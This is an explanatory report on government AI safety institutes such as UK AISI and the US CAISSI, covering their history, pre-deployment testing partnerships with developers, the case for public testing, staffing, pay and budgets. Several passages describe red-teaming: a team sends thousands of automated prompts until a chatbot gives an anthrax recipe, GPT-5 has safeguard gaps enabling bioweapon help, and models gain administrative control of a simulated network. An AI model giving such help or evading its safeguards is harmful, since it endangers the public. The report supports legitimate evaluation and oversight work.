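# Government AI safety institutes as technical partners of frontier AI developers

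## What government AI safety institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models and research their risks. Most such institutes have no power to approve or ban a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates from November 2023 and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation for this work. The United States founded a counterpart the same year, and about a dozen other governments have followed. The institutes do much of their work in partnership with AI developers. A developer gives government staff an unreleased model, and the staff look for dangerous abilities and gaps in the protections, then share their findings in time for the developer to act on them.

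Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. Frontier models from 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or training compute.

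A frontier model gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of data, not from line-by-line programming, so its developer has to find out afterwards what it can do. Finding out early matters because some mistakes are hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Where harm could be widespread and difficult to undo, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance.

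Developers run such tests themselves, but an outside tester adds a result from someone who does not profit from the release. Marta Granados Hernández argues in an opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, that governments do not want to depend on the companies' own claims. Government institutes can also draw on national security information that the companies lack. Outside testers can use questions that are new to the model. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a good score may reflect familiarity with the test. A competent private tester can offer all of these advantages except access to national security information.

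### The basic terms

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the US institute. Its 600 questions cover "dual-use" topics, such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, where the same knowledge could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly.

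Safeguards are the trained refusals, input and output filters, and account monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is applying a trained refusal. A model's safeguards may not match its abilities. In DualChem, for example, Scale's researchers found that models still answered most of the questions they classed as potentially dual-use.

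Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before others do. When UK AISI red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that, according to CEPA, would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. This may overstate the finding, because a gap in the safeguards lets dangerous answers through, but those answers might not be enough to build a weapon.

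A pre-deployment test is any test of a model before its developer releases it to the public. It can use any method, such as a capability evaluation or a red-teaming exercise. One recent case used a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how UK AISI, with help from the US firm SpecterOps, built the network of a fictional research company without planting a route for an attacker to find. The testers gave the models nothing but the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

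The Turkish public broadcaster TRT Haber reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that, according to OpenAI, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. The testers had the safeguards switched off to measure the model's ability. The models also faced no human defenders, and a router fault in the test range gave them a better starting position than the designers had intended. The result therefore shows what the model can do on a fairly lenient network, and is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get from it.

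### How the British and American institutes began

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, joined the British government in June 2023 to lead what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher when he arrived, he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Five months later, the taskforce opened the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, with demonstrations of what the models could do. As a result of the summit, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, put the taskforce on a longer-term footing as the AI Safety Institute (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Neither the companies' agreement nor the institute was based on a statute.

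By February 2024 the institute had begun pre-deployment testing. Hogarth listed four areas of work: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society, systems that act with some autonomy, and the strength of safeguards. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and ministers said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the official purpose more than the research. The institute still gives human influence (the use of AI to sway people's views) and societal resilience as examples of its work. It also gives alignment (how reliably a model behaves as intended) and control (how people can oversee a model that does not), neither of which appeared by name in Hogarth's 2024 list.

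The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. A consortium of companies, universities and other organisations followed in 2024, with about 200 industry partners at its launch, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The institute has since changed its name twice, and the two changes differ considerably in substance.

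In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, which described it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing and collaborative research (NIST, 2025). The new name dropped the word "safety", and the consortium's name later did too. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reproduces the new task list, which concentrated on capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list also included assessing international AI competition and the adoption of foreign systems, a job that has little to do with safety in the older sense.

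The second change followed from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order changes federal terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. The centre's tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely match those of 2025. The partnership with Scale that produced DualChem began in February 2025, under the institute's original name, and continued through both changes.

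### Other governments and the International Network

The table lists the main bodies elsewhere, with the British and American ones for comparison. Germany, Brazil, Israel and Kenya also have similar institutes or offices.

| Government | Body | Parent | Main task | Legal power over models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests before and after release; risk research | None |
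| US | CAISSI | Commerce Department, through NIST | National security evaluations; voluntary guidance | None |
| EU | AI Office | European Commission | Oversight of general-purpose models | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Guidance on evaluation | None |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Infocomm Media Development Authority, with Nanyang Technological University | Testing methods and research | None |
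| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Science ministry, through a state research institute | Evaluation and research | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research on risks and evaluation | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Monitoring of capabilities and risks; advice | None |
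| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordination of existing state laboratories | None |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Research through partner institutions | None |
| China | Several research bodies, among them Beijing-AISI | No single ministry | Research and international exchange | None of their own |

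The British entry may soon need correcting. The government published a speech by the AI minister, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), under the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Seven weeks later, on 30 November 2026, the web page of de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still placed the institute in the science department.

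Ten of these governments, counting the EU as one, share methods through a forum that began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India and China are not members. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute had dropped "safety" from its own name ten months earlier, and the American institute six months earlier.

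The Network mostly produces shared methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network's first best practice document, which covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, how to make results from different testers comparable, and how to improve elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing budget used to bring out a model's full ability). The document's intended readers include private evaluators. Members also work in pairs. In May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on frontier capabilities and made staff exchanges possible, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

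### How an institute differs from its neighbours

A regulator can order a company to act and penalise it for refusing, but UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Only legislation could change that. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", but he still offered companies the institute's evaluations with no obligation to accept (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The EU AI Office is the exception in the table because it has both technical staff and enforcement powers.

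A standards body writes methods and specifications for others to apply, and it need not test any particular product. CAISSI blurs this distinction because it sits inside a US standards agency and both evaluates models and drafts guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on one such draft, about measuring uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. UK AISI is also taking on standards work, as the Prime Minister has commissioned it to publish details of new international standards for discussion at the G20.

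Private evaluators often specialise. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models could replicate themselves autonomously, and Apollo Research, a London start-up, looks for deception and scheming. They may match an institute's technical skill, but they do not answer to ministers or decide what a government should do with a finding. For DualChem, for example, the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale built the test, but Fenkell told FedScoop that analysis and policy had to remain with the government. A developer's own test team is better placed than any outsider to follow training as it happens and press colleagues for changes, but its employer wants to sell the product.

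### The course of one partnership

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for assessment before public release and further testing afterwards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements were voluntary.

The type of access testers get affects what they can learn. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, because testers learn little about a model's ability when it refuses to answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part.

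The staff then test both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They often have to build new tests. UK AISI had planned to use its hardened cyber range for several months, TRT Haber reported, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

An institute gives the developer feedback before the model is released, and the developer decides what to fix. According to CEPA, UK AISI reported a dozen or more vulnerabilities in GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed all of them before launch. An institute without legal powers can urge a developer to fix a vulnerability or retest the fix, but it cannot hold back the release.

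The report comes last, and different readers may get it at different times. Burnham had the cyber range findings before his warning on 30 November. The public saw them the next day, about two weeks after OpenAI had released the model. Some material is never published. In a contribution to the Network's discussions that the AI Security Institute summarises, Canada's institute advises evaluators to publish their purpose and method but withhold sensitive test data and the details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing that material could help an attacker and could leak the test into the training of later models.

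## Whether government should do the testing itself

The case for government testing combines three claims, and each depends on different conditions. The most modest is that government should be able to check what developers say about their models. A stronger claim is that a government team can do technical work as good as the best anywhere. The strongest is that government may lead in evaluation, even though companies are far ahead in building models.

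If officials have to act on developers' statements that could be wrong or slanted, government needs to be able to check them. Checking takes enough skill to tell a sound test from a poor one, but officials could review tests run by others instead of running every test themselves. A government team could be a useful check on developers even if it fell well short of the best company teams. To match those teams, a government has to recruit people developers also want to hire, equip them well and get them access to unreleased models. To lead, it needs some advantage in evaluation that outweighs a developer's knowledge of its own model.

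### Why government needs to be able to check

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued for public capacity to measure AI more than two years before UK AISI existed. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at Anthropic, which he had co-founded. They observed that governments used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but learned about AI largely by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They proposed that governments repeatedly measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have, to catch changes early.

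Whittlestone and Clark wanted much of the capacity for testing AI to sit inside government. They argued that officials who set the objectives would get results relevant to their decisions, and that public servants who learned to analyse AI could advise other departments. A government that owned its datasets and tools could also use them to study new questions without depending on a supplier. They expected governments to pay universities and companies for some of the work, especially where it needed deeper expertise. Their case was for public control and a core of public skill, and they did not claim that government would do the work better than others.

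They also did not propose the pre-deployment tests that institutes run today. In a footnote, they specified that governments would examine commercially available systems and seek no more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get. One of their main examples was face recognition. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Testing a product already on sale works reasonably well for a fault like that, because the company can correct it.

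The argument for earlier access also assumes that some harm could occur at or before release. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, with protection for whistleblowers. Reporting would alert officials to the model, but they would still need someone who could judge whether the developer's account was accurate.

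At least one developer agrees. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) calls testing under the company's own safety policy insufficient because it relies on a single private company's decisions. Anthropic (2025) later told the US government that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them, but that officials first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. In written answers published by US Congress (2025), the company asked for a law to make CAISI permanent.

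Anthropic has its own interests here. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government to have the power to block dangerous releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. The company's admission about its own testing is still somewhat credible, because it gives critics a reason to doubt the company's assurances.

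### What a public body might do better

The most familiar argument for a public tester is that it has no product to sell. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) lists independence among the main benefits of outside evaluation, including independence in choosing which risks to test. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined UK AISI, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024) that most people at AI companies mean well, but market forces constantly push them to put speed before caution. Jade Leung, who left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer, told Perrigo of TIME in 2024 that decisions about governing AI should belong to a body that represents the public.

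Having nothing to sell makes a tester more believable, but it doesn't improve the tests. Charities and universities can have the same advantage. It is therefore a better argument for having government check developers' statements than for any claim about technical excellence.

Secret knowledge of weapons and attackers can improve tests. To judge whether a model makes an attack more likely, a tester has to know which steps defeat most attackers, who might try, and what they could already do without help. UK AISI calls this risk modelling and notes that it often requires highly sensitive information. In its 2024 post, Anthropic accepts that some national security questions involve classified capabilities, which only certain governments can evaluate effectively, but it expects companies and universities to develop the vast majority of tests. Anthropic's later post, *Strengthening our safeguards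 through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, credits governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. It adds that this expertise helps when governments combine it with knowledge of machine learning, so they also need technical staff.

This is the best reason to expect government to lead in evaluation, but it applies mainly to biological, chemical and cyber misuse, where the attackers are people whom security agencies already study. It applies much less to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Agencies have no intelligence on an attacker of that kind, and experts still disagree about how plausible the threat is.

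An institute that works with several developers can also run the same tests on rival models. UK AISI periodically tests sets of publicly available systems to tell whether a new model's score is unusual. Since 2017, NIST has ranked face recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) proposes a similar service for frontier models.

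Developers can test each other's models only to a limited extent. Anthropic told Congress that it had tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that the model would answer questions about biological weapons. But DeepSeek had published R1 for anyone to download. A company is unlikely to give a competitor an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off, and it can easily dismiss a competitor's criticism. Private evaluators could make the same comparisons as a government institute if several developers gave them access, so government shares this advantage with other neutral outsiders.

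Being inside government matters more for what happens to the findings. Whittlestone and Clark expected a closer link between the people who measure and the people who decide, and Irving's experience supports them. He had moved into government partly because he thought technical work close to policy was even more short-staffed than safety research as a whole. He recalled in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that in his first few days colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024. He also told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. He said UK AISI would present its own research together with work by METR or Apollo Research, and foreign officials took the combined work more seriously than they would have taken the private groups alone.

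Irving has reason to present the institute favorably, since both of his posts encourage readers to apply for jobs there. He also says that much of its influence happens behind the scenes, where outsiders cannot check it. If he is right, part of government's advantage is in delivering other people's evaluations, which it can do without having the best evaluators.

Cost also matters, because evaluating a model takes far less computing power than training one. Brookings puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $100 million. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on UK AISI's hardened cyber range cost a median of $168. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because $168 covers a single run and excludes the people who built the network, but $100 million would pay for almost 600,000 such runs. The main expense of UK AISI's more in-depth methods, such as expert red-teaming and studies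 with human participants, is people's time.

Low computing costs therefore remove an obstacle to a public body building models, but they give government no advantage over developers and private evaluators, who have the same low costs. The argument is also weaker for tests that involve a lot of further training.

### Objections and replies

**Developers have deeper access and more computing power.** A developer's staff can follow a model throughout training, inspect its internals and run experiments that need more computing power than any institute has. Irving held a version of this view when he left DeepMind. He thought he was setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to fit better inside a company.

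In 2026 he called this "a bad take". He still thinks some work is easiest to do at a developer, such as experiments with full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or with full access to the internals of the most capable models. But he now thinks he was wrong to assume that this work mattered most. He thinks habit and some groupthink keep company safety teams within a narrow set of strategies, and that outside groups might supply strategies that work.

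His admission is good evidence that outsiders can do valuable research, but weaker evidence that they should be civil servants. He says UK AISI's work is sometimes good because the institute is part of government, and sometimes just because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. Better access can also narrow the gap in evaluation. In 2024 UK AISI asked developers for versions of their models without refusal training, the ability to train them further, and regular discussions with the companies' own testers. The institutes' record can largely settle this objection by showing whether they find problems that developers missed and whether limited access has led them to wrong conclusions.

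**Government could hire private evaluators instead.** *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who does the checking in nine existing auditing regimes, most of them American. In aviation, where the potential harm is high and claims are costly to verify, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body oversees them.

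Applying this pattern to AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks that need deep access or sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could run standard benchmarks and most audits of a company's governance and security. They also warn that auditors tend to be lenient when the company they audit selects them, because they want to be selected again. A government could remove that incentive by appointing the private auditors, though some would need security clearance.

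The study describes how regimes divide the work but does not measure which division works best. Its conclusion about AI also depends heavily on how dangerous AI turns out to be. The researchers scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as potential harm, uncertainty and the sensitivity of information. Financial products scored 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, or from slightly above financial products to slightly above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are modest could use the same method to argue for a mostly private system.

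In June 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay together with a legislative proposal on frontier model testing that would divide the work differently. Qualified third parties would test models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could speed those risks up, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model. Under this plan, government would have to judge tests well but would not have to be the best at running them.

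However, a government that never ran tests might be a poor judge of them. Stein and colleagues advise institutes to build their expertise by doing audits, and point out that private firms with the best access do not always share what they learn, citing the Enron scandal, in which financial auditors withheld information. Evidence could show whether private evaluators do equally good work, but who should hold the secrets and answer for the decision is a political question.

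**An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may go easy on them.** Institutes without legal powers need developers to keep inviting them back. Their position is similar to the lenient auditor's, except that they risk losing access rather than a fee. CEPA credits the British institute's recruits from DeepMind and other leading companies with helping to build trust, but such close ties could also make criticism awkward.

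UK AISI argues for partnership because developers can use its feedback to strengthen their safeguards, so a company has a reason to welcome bad news before release. Refusing could also make people wonder what the company had to hide. Stein and colleagues recommend a firmer remedy, a legal guarantee of access. The record can show whether institutes publish unwelcome findings and whether developers then shut them out. It is much less likely to show criticisms that staff softened or never wrote down, so a clean record would not fully answer the objection.

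**Official testing may give false assurance.** Getting dangerous help from a model shows that the danger exists, but failing to get it may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was still far from being able to claim that its tests bring out a model's full ability. It also judged the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Anthropic's 2024 post warns against a testing system that is easy to run but does not measure safety accurately. An institute's official standing makes its warnings persuasive, but it could also lead people to read too much into a clean result.

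An institute can answer this objection by publishing the limits of each test and refusing to issue a pass mark. Readers may skip the caveats, but without the institute they would have only the developer's own assurance, which could also mislead them. The objection is strong if serious faults keep turning up in models soon after reassuring official tests, or if companies advertise those tests as approval.

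**Politics may distort the results.** A government tester has no product to sell, but it still has to please ministers. Whittlestone and Clark expected a government function to last longer than a project at a think tank or company, but in March 2025 Brookings described the US institute as temporary. Brookings called for a statute, adequate funding and nonpartisan technical staff. Three months later, the administration gave the institute a new list of tasks.

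A government may also want its own AI industry to do well. Whittlestone and Clark proposed using the same measurements to watch for harm, compare countries' strength in AI and encourage commercial growth. An institute with all of those jobs might hesitate to embarrass a national champion.

If testers are kept far from ministers, their findings may not reach them. Whittlestone and Clark worried that a measurement body might not connect to the right parts of government, and advised starting with small projects that met a clear policy need. But working closely with ministers also makes it easier for ministers to pressure the testers. A statute and published methods can reduce that risk while keeping the two in contact. The record can show whether politicians have changed a particular result, but a future government could still do so.

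These arguments also apply much more to some governments than to others. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI proves as critical as nuclear energy or aviation. Irving advises other countries' institutes to do some of their own research to build technical skill, but to pool their evidence rather than each try to evaluate every risk, as UK AISI nearly does. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA that he doubts any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

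## Hiring the people and building the tools

Testing a frontier model takes several kinds of expertise, and few people have them all. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express describes four members of UK AISI's red team asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Devising such an attack takes machine-learning research, and running it at scale takes engineering. Someone trained in biology then has to judge whether the recipe would work.

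The UK AI Security Institute recruits researchers and engineers for different jobs, though staff can move between them. According to its job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, research scientists choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers build the systems that run them. For cyber security, the institute recruits from the intelligence agencies and works with outside firms, such as SpecterOps on its hardened cyber range.

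A civil service struggles to hire the specialists an AI safety institute needs. Machine-learning researchers and engineers can earn far more in industry, and specialists in weapons and cyber attacks may need security clearance to see secret material. Computing power is also hard to budget for, because it is expensive and a new model can create a sudden need for it, whereas governments tend to plan spending years ahead.

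### Pay

UK AISI pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance", which they can spend however they like. The red team advertisement gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
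| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up almost half of the pay at Level 7. The institute also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary, worth about £21,600 a year at that level. According to the advertisement, the job is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data staff because it requires deep knowledge of frontier AI.

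Even so, the institute pays far less than industry. According to the New York Times, many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The top of the institute's pay scale is about $195,000, less than a tenth of a $2 million package. Packages that large go to the most sought-after people, so the gap is probably smaller for a typical engineer. The scale has also not kept up with prices. JobLeads' *Research Engineer*, a copy of an institute advertisement from spring 2025, gives the same totals for Levels 5 to 7. By September 2026 the base salary at Level 7 had risen by £5,835, but the allowance had fallen by the same amount.

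The government has offered much higher pay for one senior scientific post. In June 2026 it advertised for two equal co-leaders of the AI Security Institute. The *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000, while the *Director AISI* advertisement offered £100,000 to £162,500 for the person in charge of policy, national security and operations.

To recruit everyone else, the institute has to compete on the work itself, offering access to unreleased models, freedom to publish, and research without pressure to ship a product. Some staff described their time there to the New York Times as a government "tour of duty". That attitude helps with recruitment, but staff who see the job this way expect to leave.

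Joining can mean giving up equity as well as salary. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and at the time of the report it could soon be worth $900 billion. Recruits from frontier developers could face a similar choice if they hold shares in their former employer.

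### Hiring rules and security clearance

Civil service recruitment is meant to treat applicants equally, but this can make specialists harder to spot. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at UK AISI, gave hiding applicants' names and using standardised panel assessments as examples in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. A panel that doesn't know who an applicant is cannot easily look up their papers, which may be the best evidence of their ability.

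Wallich said the institute had used special recruitment flexibilities to get around some of these problems. It piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the interviews and oversight. The AI Security Institute tells technical applicants to expect one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and two to four interviews.

Wallich also complained of rigid promotion structures. The pay scale has no technical band above £145,000, so the next step for a researcher at that level is a leadership post, which may involve much less research.

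Security vetting rules are harder for the institute to change. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, one of the red team's two leaders, is an American who joined instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. All recruits need a basic background check, which is enough for many jobs. However, the counter-terrorist check and the next level, security clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed vetting, the level above that, usually requires ten years.

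A researcher newly arrived from California could therefore begin testing models almost immediately but might wait two years to discuss the relevant intelligence. Wallich said the rules can stop such experts from sharing their technical knowledge in classified settings. This weakens one of the best arguments for government testing, which is that a government can combine classified knowledge about attackers with knowledge of machine learning.

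The two leadership advertisements suggest a partial solution, which is to require security clearance for only some staff. The director needs clearance and leads the work with the national security agencies, while the chief research officer's advertisement lists only the baseline check. Cleared staff could turn intelligence into questions that their colleagues can test. But those colleagues may not be able to see the original material, so they could miss something an expert would notice.

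Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, thought that working inside government had become easier. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that when the institute used its freedom to produce results, officials tended to give it more freedom. A new institute is less able to gain freedom this way because it needs some before it has any results to show.

### Senior departures in 2026

Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote those reflections as he prepared to leave. He said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, planned to start a nonprofit there, and would remain an adviser to the institute. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported the nonprofit's launch in June under the name Sequent. It was later renamed Resolution. Its founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who left UK AISI's alignment team, and it said more researchers from the team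 were joining.

Two other leaders left their posts within months. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had taken the job after the founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the science department. Jade Leung gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances.

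None of these public accounts gives pay or civil service rules as a reason. The institute also kept some of its leaders' experience, since Leung became vice-chair and de Zoete had helped set it up. But developers and ministers deal with senior staff personally, and successors may need time to build the same trust. The government seems to expect more turnover among scientists. It asked candidates for director to stay at least three years and candidates for chief research officer to stay one, though neither request is binding.

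UK AISI competes for staff with Resolution as well as with AI companies. Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. More alignment research fits UK AISI's aims, but the institute may lose staff it has trained to Resolution and have to train replacements.

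### Budgets and headcounts

The science department, DSIT, allocated UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The American centre receives $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio. The New York Times converted pounds at about $1.33, which gives:

- 2025/26: £66 million × 1.33 = about $88 million, or 8.8 times the American budget.
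- 2026/27: £60 million × 1.33 = about $80 million, or 8 times the American budget.

The Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which matches the 2026/27 figure. The New York Times compared $10 million for one year with £360 million of British government backing, a ratio of 48 to one. The £360 million must cover several years, since it is about six times the British institute's annual budget.

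The gap between the British and American budgets will probably widen. The British government's autumn 2026 budget included another £120 million for the institute, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). If the government spread that over three years on top of the existing £60 million a year, the institute would have £100 million a year, or about 13 times the American budget. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had lobbied for the increase, and OpenAI has called for more money for the American centre.

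Each country spends more than these budgets show. Specialists from other American agencies can take part in the centre's tests, and if their own agencies pay them, the $10 million understates American spending. The British figure covers more than testing, because the institute also funds research elsewhere.

The New York Times reports that UK AISI has "roughly 100 employees", but the director's advertisement gives about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. The newspaper's figure probably leaves out most of the staff in policy, operations and similar roles. The technical team has grown quickly. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, less than a year after Hogarth found a single AI researcher in the department.

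UK AISI's £60 million comes to £300,000 for each of its 200 staff, which has to cover computing, contractors and grants as well as pay. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales at around $250,000. At that rate, the US centre's $10 million would pay for 40 people and nothing else. The federal ceiling is higher than UK AISI's top technical band, so pay limits alone cannot explain why the US centre is so much smaller. The Associated Press also reports that the centre has lost staff and has no permanent director.

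The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries. It recommends that the government also prepare to bring in outside experts quickly during a national security crisis. It notes that the people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government, and that temporary staff let officials match skills to the threat.

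Bringing in outside experts when needed makes sense for a sudden emergency. It works less well for routine pre-deployment testing, because developers release new models all the time and testers need to know the tools and earlier results. Many of the best outside experts also work for the companies whose models the government would test. A permanent team could bring in such experts for a crisis and check their work.

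### Computing power

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The machines belong to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, and to a programme to build a much larger one. The institute shares them with other users, and their value is separate from its annual budget. Priority matters because waiting several weeks for computing could make a pre-deployment test useless.

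Public supercomputers are most useful for open-weight models, because the institute can run these models as it chooses and train them further. The supercomputers help much less with closed models, which normally run on their developers' servers. Testing a closed model therefore depends on how much use the developer allows and who pays for it.

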